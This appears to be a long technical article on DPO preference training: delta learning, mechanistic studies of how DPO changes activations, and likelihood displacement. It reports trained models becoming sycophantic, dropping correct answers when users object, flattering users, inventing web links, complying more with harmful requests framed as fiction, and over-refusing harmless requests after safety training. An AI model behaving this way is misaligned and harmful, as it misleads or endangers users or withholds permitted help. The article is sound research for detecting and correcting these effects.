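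Geng and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, starting from its SFT version. The original Tülu 3 preference data used answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o's judgements later matched that assumption 80.5% of the time.

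| Model | Average over 11 tests |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| After DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. But Qwen 3B was about as good as the student, so the last row tests the hypothesis better. In that row, the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 11 points below the student, and the student still gained two points.

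Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Gains grew with the gap in quality between the two answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, which are also strong. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during those runs, so training may have made good answers less likely.

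### Why the difference is enough

Suppose that one model writes every chosen answer, with probabilities $p_C$, and another writes every rejected answer, with probabilities $p_R$. Someone who sees two answers without labels can work out the chance that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

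This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, likewise identify this as the reward that best explains such labels. Putting it into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

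When one model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones, DPO makes an answer more probable if the first model is more likely than the second to write it, even if both write it rarely. The loss doesn't include the absolute quality of the answers.

The exponent also explains why the student can overshoot. If 6% of chosen answers and 3% of rejected ones open with a compliment, and the two writers differ in nothing else, then at β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. A student that opened with a compliment 5% of the time before training would do so about 99% of the time at the optimum. Real training moves in that direction but stops far short of the optimum.

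Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. Each model is a direction in space, and one direction gives the right answers. Training moves the student along the difference between its two teachers' directions. If the better teacher's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the right one and the worse teacher's has 0.1, the difference has a component of 0.2 towards the right direction, even though both teachers are poor. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these rarely line up with the student's errors, so for most pairs of teachers the student improves if training stops early enough. Real language models can differ more systematically, and then the student may pick up a particular fault along with the improvement.

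### Olmo 3's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adopted delta learning for Olmo 3, the open model family that it presented in *Olmo 3* (2025). According to Blank and colleagues, the preference data for its Instruct model, part of a collection named Dolci, come from three sources:

- 125,000 pairs with a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B;
- 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked a winner and a loser from a pool of 23 open models;
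- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) reproduced the DPO stage and measured its benefit on 17 tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. The average score rose from 54.1% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 69.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the delta pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used the same two Qwen3 models to write pairs for other student models. In several runs the average score changed by less than 1%, including a gain of about 0.7% for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

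### Length and formatting

Length is one of the easiest differences to learn. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a rise of 0.02 per token adds 8 to the log-ratio of a 400-token answer but 2 to that of a 100-token answer. If chosen answers are usually longer, making the style of long answers slightly more likely can widen the margin on many pairs at once.

A developer can detect length bias before training by comparing the token counts of the chosen and rejected answers. The effect can be large. For example, short chosen answers left the "Socratic" Llama replying in about three words.

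One remedy changes the loss. Bhalla and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, use a general version called reward shaping, and compare it to a length correction that Park and colleagues proposed for DPO in 2024. With $m$ for the margin and $s$ for a score that measures the unwanted property, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \lambda\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Suppose $s$ is length in standard deviations, λ is 1 and the chosen answer is two standard deviations longer. The pair then starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. The extra term accounts for most of the preference, so training pushes the policy less towards longer answers.

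Bhalla and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci made it use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Reward shaping, or leaving the relevant tokens out of training, brought the use of these features back towards its earlier level with little loss of accuracy. But targeting one feature, such as bold text, usually made the others rarer too.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

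Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model tested answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The table shows how often Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer.

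| Training after SFT | Switched to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO on the delta pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

On the same test, Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues then rewrote the delta pairs using 15 combinations of teachers from three model families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other preference losses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. These results fit the formula for the best policy, which depends on the ratio between the teachers.

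The pairs look harmless. Only 4% come from conversations with more than one turn. A user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and the model gives in to the user in none of them. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

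Blank and colleagues also searched for the training pairs responsible for sycophancy, using a method from Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*. They computed the average difference in internal activations between the DPO and SFT models' answers to the test questions. They then ranked training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers matched the direction of that average. The method had worked earlier on OLMo 2 7B, which began to answer harmful requests after DPO if they came with a formatting instruction. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced that behaviour by 63%. For sycophancy, removing 60,000 pairs had little effect.

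*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar problem with sycophancy. Judges and several refined probes detected almost no sycophantic signal in the data, and removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, but their failed search doesn't rule out a small group of pairs that the probes miss. The experiments with new teachers and reversed labels are stronger evidence, because the students' behaviour changed greatly while the prompts stayed the same. But they don't show that the student learns sycophancy itself from the teacher. Larger models tended to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the student may have learned something broader, such as following instructions more readily, which would also make it give in when a user orders it to correct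 itself.

To limit the increase in sycophancy, Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers that are similarly sycophantic, or using a judge to select from a large pool of models. The half of Olmo 3's data that GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half of the increase. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO on the original judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy, but sycophancy more than doubled when Qwen3 32B and 0.6B rewrote the answers. A mixed pool seems to help, though it didn't eliminate the increase in Olmo 3. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only short factual answers.

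### More answers to harmful requests

Bhalla and colleagues looked for unwanted signals in preference data before training. They ran the answers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped pairs by the features present in either answer, so that each group covered similar subjects. Within each group, they measured how much more often each feature appeared in chosen than in rejected answers. They then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data, because longer answers give every feature more chances to appear.

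These measurements explained about 90% of the variation in how much each cluster of features changed after DPO. The answers were to Dolci's own prompts, so this figure doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on new prompts. The figure was 58% in a separate version of the analysis that looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt.

One prediction was that the model would refuse less. In some pairs, a user presents a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. Ai2 (2026) credits the discovery partly to having published the individual pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipe, which let Goodfire change one part of the process and measure the result.

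Bhalla and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was removing the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one, and the other was reward shaping with a refusal score. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer across a set of safety tests.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO on filtered pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
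| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B (trained on Tülu 3 pairs) | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Both remedies kept accuracy within about a point of ordinary DPO. Reward shaping went further because it used a negative λ, which gives more weight to pairs that favour refusal and less to pairs that favour compliance. At λ = −2, a pair starts with a weight of 0.88 if its chosen answer scores one point higher for refusal than the rejected one, and 0.12 if it scores one point lower.

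This also made Olmo 3 7B less willing to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary DPO had raised the share it answered from 89.6% to 98.0%, but the share was only 93.2% with filtering and 80.4% with reward shaping, which is lower than before DPO. Filtering looks like the better choice for this model, because ordinary DPO had raised its harmful answers by only about one point.

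### Invented links, flattery and dead fish

The same search found changes that few developers would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen answers contained the scene, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. In another group, the chosen answers to confused questions about physics began with praise for the user. Bhalla and colleagues measured four such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, each on 100 prompts.

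| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented web addresses on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users asking about physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Names a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical features of the fan fiction (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The remedies had much less effect here. The only statistically reliable improvement was a reduction in invented links, which came from removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer. Most of the increase in invented links remained, so the model may have learned a broader habit of sounding authoritative. Removing the fan-fiction group didn't help, perhaps because the SFT data contain many more such stories.

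The rise in flattery was also narrow. Bhalla and colleagues found little overall change after DPO across 15 sycophancy tests, whereas Blank and colleagues measured a sharp rise in Olmo 3 7B. Bhalla's team used a different student model and averaged over many kinds of sycophancy, which could hide an increase in one kind.

### Building better pairs

When a developer wants to change one thing, the two answers should differ only in that thing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives examples from models deliberately trained to have quirks. In one dataset, the two answers have the same meaning except that the chosen one mentions Italian food. In another, they differ in a single false fact. For a third, a model rewrote answers using several prompts so that the rewrites wouldn't share a recognisable style. However, pairs that are too similar can cause likelihood displacement.

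General quality can't be isolated in this way, and Geng and colleagues got their largest gains from pairs with a fairly wide gap. For such pairs, it is worth testing the models that write the answers as well as reading the answers. Testing Qwen3 32B and 0.6B before training would have revealed the difference in sycophancy, although the pairs showed no sign of it. Simple counts of length, headings, links and refusals can reveal other differences, but they need to be made separately for each subject, because an average over 260,000 pairs would hide the flattery in the physics questions.

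A small training run with the labels reversed is another useful check, and both Geng and Blank used one. If a side effect also reverses, as sycophancy did in Olmo 3, it comes from the difference between the answers. If it appears with both the original and the reversed labels, the cause is probably something else, such as the prompts or the training settings.

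## What DPO changes inside the network

If a model answers "Who are you?" differently after DPO, the new answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the training rewrote what the model knows or changed only which of its existing behaviours it shows. Most researchers who have compared models before and after DPO favour the second explanation, but much of their evidence comes from a single behaviour, the use of toxic language.

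As a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of a thousand or more numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and some directions in this space correspond to properties of the text, such as rudeness. Each neuron computes one number from the list, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the list.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

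Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for toxicity. Many of the neurons whose vectors pointed in that direction promoted swear words and insults.

Next they applied DPO, using ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences as the chosen answers and toxic continuations as the rejected ones. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights had barely changed and the toxic neurons still had almost the same vectors. Tiny changes across the earlier layers had together shifted the activations, so these neurons responded less strongly.

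Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. To check, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Seven neurons can bring toxicity back, but this doesn't show that DPO had reduced it mainly by quietening such neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another to see how much of a behaviour they carry. The procedure had three steps:

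1. They gave the DPO-trained model 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and recorded each neuron's average activation over 20 generated tokens.
2. In the original model, they set the neurons under test to those averages.
3. They measured how far the toxicity score fell, as a share of the fall that DPO had produced.

The table shows the results for the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity and for a much larger set, which Yang and colleagues divided into four groups. The last row follows from their published toxicity scores.

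| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of the fall from 256 toxic neurons | 24% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Share of the fall from all four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain most in GPT-2, the model in which Lee and colleagues found them, and very little in Llama and Gemma.

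Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into the four groups by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away. Together the groups contain 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model, so they aren't small circuits. They include only neurons whose change in activation reduced toxicity. Changes in the other neurons increased it, which probably explains how patching the four groups could reduce toxicity more than DPO itself did.

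### The steering-vector argument

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO adds roughly the same vector to a model's activations whatever the prompt, and that this changes the model's behaviour rather than its beliefs.

Their argument begins at the last layer. Write $h$ for the final activations and $e_y$ for the output vector of token $y$. The token's logit is the dot product of the two. When two tokens compete at the same position, their log-probabilities share the same softmax denominator, which cancels:

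$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$$

DPO increases this gap, so gradient descent pushes $h$ in the direction $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that the formula holds exactly only where the two answers first diverge, and that the direction depends on which two tokens compete there. The formula therefore doesn't show that different prompts share a direction. Later in the answers the contexts differ, so $h$ differs too and the denominators no longer cancel. The argument fits the renaming experiment unusually well because "Deep" competes with "Qwen" in pair after pair, whereas pairs that teach a whole character diverge at many different words.

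Raina and colleagues' measurements are better evidence for a shared direction. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two general preference datasets, keeping the output vectors frozen. For each new prompt, they subtracted the original model's final activations from the trained model's. They then averaged these differences into one vector, $v^*$. Most of the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^*$, where 1 means the same direction.

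Subtracting $v^*$ from the trained model's activations weakened the effects of DPO, and subtracting it at full strength made the model behave almost like the original. Raina and colleagues also added multiples of $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$ to the original model's activations. Moderate multiples improved its alignment scores and made it less toxic, while larger ones made its answers drift off topic.

These interventions add less evidence than they seem to. If DPO shifted the final activations by roughly $v^*$ on nearly every prompt, subtracting $v^*$ must undo most of that shift. The experiment that added a vector used a different one, calculated from pairs of tokens, and Raina and colleagues treat the two vectors as the same without showing that they match.

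They also examined the shifts on many prompts together, using singular values, which measure how much of the combined shift lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second value was usually less than a tenth of the first, so the combined shift was close to rank one, with most of it along a single direction. This pattern was strongest in layers 22 to 30, near the top of the network.

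### Many neurons, one direction

A change spread over half a model's neurons can produce a shift along one direction because the neurons' contributions add together. Small contributions in a shared direction accumulate, while unrelated ones largely cancel. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each add 0.01 along a shared direction and 0.1 in a random direction at right angles to it. The total is 100 along the shared direction but only about 10 at right angles to it, even though each neuron's random contribution is ten times as large as its shared one.

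Yang and colleagues deliberately made a similar change without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, raising those whose vectors pointed away from toxicity and lowering those whose vectors pointed towards it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. Lee and colleagues had also seen a consistent shift in GPT-2's activations along with the tiny weight changes. So the neuron studies and the steering-vector account can both be right about where the activations end up.

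### What one direction leaves out

Even if one vector reproduces most of a behaviour, DPO may have taught the model other things. A shift with a cosine of 0.94 to $v^*$ still has a component perpendicular to $v^*$ that is about a third as long as the whole shift. This component varies between prompts, so it could contain whatever the model learned about particular kinds of request. The small second singular value doesn't rule this out, because the perpendicular components can point in many different directions, with little movement along any one of them.

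Raina and colleagues trained with β = 1, ten times the usual value, which also made a simple result more likely by keeping the policy close to the reference model. They took only one set of final activations per prompt, so their measurements don't show whether the shift changes as the model writes its answer.

A vector can also produce a behaviour without being what DPO learned. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, took 100 preference pairs and subtracted the average activations on rejected answers from those on chosen ones. Adding the resulting vector, without any training, improved mathematics and coding scores more than DPO did on the same pairs, although 100 pairs is very little data for DPO. A single direction isn't always enough to match DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues subtracted their classifier's toxicity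 direction at the last layer and achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

DPO's effect on the weights is more complicated than its effect on the activations. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after DPO. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT typically leaves only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were in every layer, and the changes to each weight matrix averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

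This is compatible with a near rank-one shift in activations. If many prompts produce similar activations, even a complicated change to the weights will move those activations in much the same way, though it could affect unusual prompts quite differently. Weights that appear unchanged may also have received small updates that were lost to rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart.

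Researchers have offered two explanations for why DPO changes so few weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* attributes this partly to gradients cancelling out on tokens that both answers share. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a pair's gradient were close to zero. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues think the main reason is that the training answers resemble what the model would already write, since SFT on such answers also changed few weights.

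Other evidence suggests that DPO does alter a model's internal representations. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods, including DPO and PPO. They tested how well a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers by their activations. The classifier did worse after DPO in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and many features that the original and trained models shared had rotated to new directions. Yet DPO hardly changed these models' scores on a conversation benchmark (from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen3). Sinha and colleagues didn't intervene on the rotated features, so we don't know whether the rotation affects behaviour.

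The training data probably matter as well. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train one set of low-rank adapters on many concepts, with the concept given alongside each instruction. The adapters shifted activations differently in different contexts, and their average shift matched an ordinary steering vector more closely for some concepts than for others. A single dominant direction may therefore be typical of DPO on fairly uniform preferences rather than of the loss itself.

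### Does DPO leave knowledge in place?

The steering-vector experiments don't establish how DPO affects a model's knowledge. Raina and colleagues list TruthfulQA among their measures but report no scores on it or any other test of knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training leaves facts stored in the same locations, while adapting the model's existing representations of knowledge and developing new ones. That result covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show the effect of DPO alone.

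The behavioural evidence is mixed. Exam scores mostly stayed the same when Maiya and colleagues trained models to take on new characters, but Bhalla and colleagues' Llama model got better at naming benchmarks after DPO. The model may have learned new names or become more likely to guess.

Nothing in the DPO loss guarantees that a model's knowledge stays the same while its behaviour changes. If two answers differ only in one factual claim, training pushes the model towards the version in the chosen answer, even if that version is false. Typical preference pairs differ mainly in tone, length and willingness to help, so it is plausible that training on them changes the model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge alone.

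Raina and colleagues' claim about belief is harder to test, though one experiment found that a trained preference also shows up in an internal measure. *The Value Axis* (2026) studies a direction in activation space that appears to encode whether a model is "on the right track". The paper used DPO to train 50 models to prefer one word each. In 44 of them, the preferred word ranked highest on this axis more often after training than before, and the average increase across all 50 was 15 percentage points. However, raising an option's position on the axis within the prompt didn't make the model choose it more often, so the axis may reflect the preference without causing it.

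### Evidence about personas

These results may not carry over to a model's name or character, because toxicity is a narrow property that a classifier can detect from a few words. The neuron studies also used models with 355 million to 8 billion parameters that continued text, not chat assistants with an identity to change.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from Olmo 3 7B at different points in pretraining. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding them to the finished assistant's activations still brought out the traits, so later training, including DPO, hadn't erased them.

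The same impoliteness vector had less effect on the model after SFT, but the evil and sycophantic vectors lost effect only at the DPO stage. The reinforcement learning that followed made little further difference. In a second model, Apertus 8B, the trait directions also survived, and their effects weakened less overall, except for evil.

A model can become less sensitive to an added trait vector and still show more of the trait. In Blank and colleagues' tests, the DPO stage made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic, even though adding the sycophancy vector had less effect than before. Olmo's developers weren't using DPO to install a particular character, so the study shows that old trait directions can survive DPO, but not how DPO creates a new persona.

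Wang and colleagues examined models trained for a persona. They extracted one direction for "peer" and another for "dignity", and found that steering between the two worked best in the model trained with Lag-DPO. This suggests that the two manners were distinct in that model, but it doesn't show what training changed to make them so.

Neither study measured how activations shift when DPO gives an assistant a new name or character. Raina and colleagues' method could be used to test this on the Deep Qwen model. If subtracting one average vector restored the old name in answers to reworded questions, without changing answers about Qwen as a product, the new identity would look much like a steering vector. The result might be different for a character, since the characters Maiya and colleagues trained generally persisted better than steered ones when the model was told to drop them.

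## Likelihood displacement: when the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely while the loss falls. The harm depends on which other answers become more likely instead.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as training that reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic when those answers are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning. The log-probabilities that a developer monitors during training look the same in both cases, so the developer has to read the model's new outputs to tell them apart.

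### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many training examples or tokens, or on the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that largely ruled out interference. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

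| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | – |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No" | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | – |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
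| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability was harmless. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" dropped to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were "yes" and the same word with a space in front, so the model still agreed with the statement. The catastrophic cases came from pairs in which the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

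Razin and colleagues found similar results in models trained without the SFT stage, and with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. Displacement can therefore occur without a large dataset, long answers or prior SFT, although each of these may make it worse.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

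Training was meant to raise the refusal rate but lowered it, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama on the training prompts. The rate fell similarly on held-out prompts.

The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO made one refusal less likely in favour of another, as it had with "Never" and "No", and the models became more likely to comply. No pair ranked compliance above refusal, whereas some pairs in Olmo 3's preference data do.

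The size of the effect varies greatly with the training set-up. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the Gemma experiment with one epoch at a low learning rate, and refusals fell only from 80.5% to 77.0%. With other data, DPO can increase refusals instead. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied DPO to models from eight families using a public safety dataset. The models became much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa also tracked the chosen answers in Gemma 2 and found that they became less likely. A fall in the chosen answers' likelihood therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become less safe.

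### Why the chosen answer can fall

If training could change each token's logit independently, as the renaming example assumed, DPO would move only the logits of the two competing tokens, and the chosen token would always become more likely.

A real model computes every logit from the same final activations (the hidden state). As in the steering-vector argument, each token's logit is the dot product of these activations with the token's output vector, and DPO moves the activations in the direction $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$. This changes the logits of all tokens, including those in neither answer.

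An invented example with three tokens shows how the chosen token can become less likely. The output vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", and they stay fixed. "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, so a training step moves the activations by (1, 0) − (1.5, 1) = (−0.5, −1).

| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
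| Change in logit per step | −0.5 | −1.75 | +0.5 |
| Probability before training | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| After one step | 74.8% | 1.3% | 23.9% |
| After three steps | 29.7% | 0.04% | 70.2% |
| Independent logits, same gap as after one step | 92.6% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

Pushing "No" up raises its logit by 1, but pushing "Never" down lowers the logit of "No" by 1.5, because their vectors point partly in the same direction. The vector for "Yes" points the opposite way, so its logit falls by 1 from the first push and rises by 1.5 from the second. The odds of "No" over "Never" still rise by a factor of 3.5 with every step, so the DPO loss falls.

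Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for very small training steps, treating the activations and output vectors as freely adjustable. The chosen token's probability tends to fall more when its output vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's. Every other token's probability rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are words with similar meanings, the subtraction can remove most of what their vectors share and leave a direction that has little to do with either word. This is how a word with the opposite meaning can gain probability.

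A condition in Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extends the argument to whole answers and all of a model's weights. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step on the pair makes the chosen answer less likely if

$$s_w \cdot s_l > \lVert s_w \rVert^2, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \cos(s_w, s_l)\,\frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert} > 1$$

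In the first form, the left side is how much pushing down the rejected answer's likelihood also lowers the chosen answer's, and the right side is how much the upward push on the chosen answer raises its likelihood. Similar answers tend to have gradients that point in similar directions, which makes the lowering effect stronger.

The lengths of the gradients also matter. In the invented example, the two gradients with respect to the activations have a cosine of only 0.33, but the one for "Never" is 6.4 times as long. The gradient for "No" is short because "No" already had a probability of 85%. Multiplying the cosine by the ratio of the lengths gives 2.1, which is above 1, so the probability of "No" falls. Displacement is therefore a particular risk when the chosen answer is already likely and the rejected one is rare.

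### A score for finding risky pairs

Razin and colleagues turned their theory into a measure that a developer can compute before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the final activations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

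The score has the same form as the condition on gradients, with summed activations in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's likelihood. The full theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. The score sets all of these coefficients to one, because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

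To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, and this pattern held for every model. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely.

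Edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement in the same test, although earlier work had suggested that pairs with nearly the same wording cause it. The chosen answers became more likely in almost all the groups ranked by edit distance, even those with the most similar wording. A third measure, which compared only the last activations of the two answers, did no better.

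CHES also depends on answer length. Different answers usually produce activations with a positive dot product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues therefore used a version that corrects for length to select data.

In the refusal experiment, that version gave higher scores to pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals than to pairs with one of each. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Replacing the pairs with human-labelled answers from many different models also avoided displacement.

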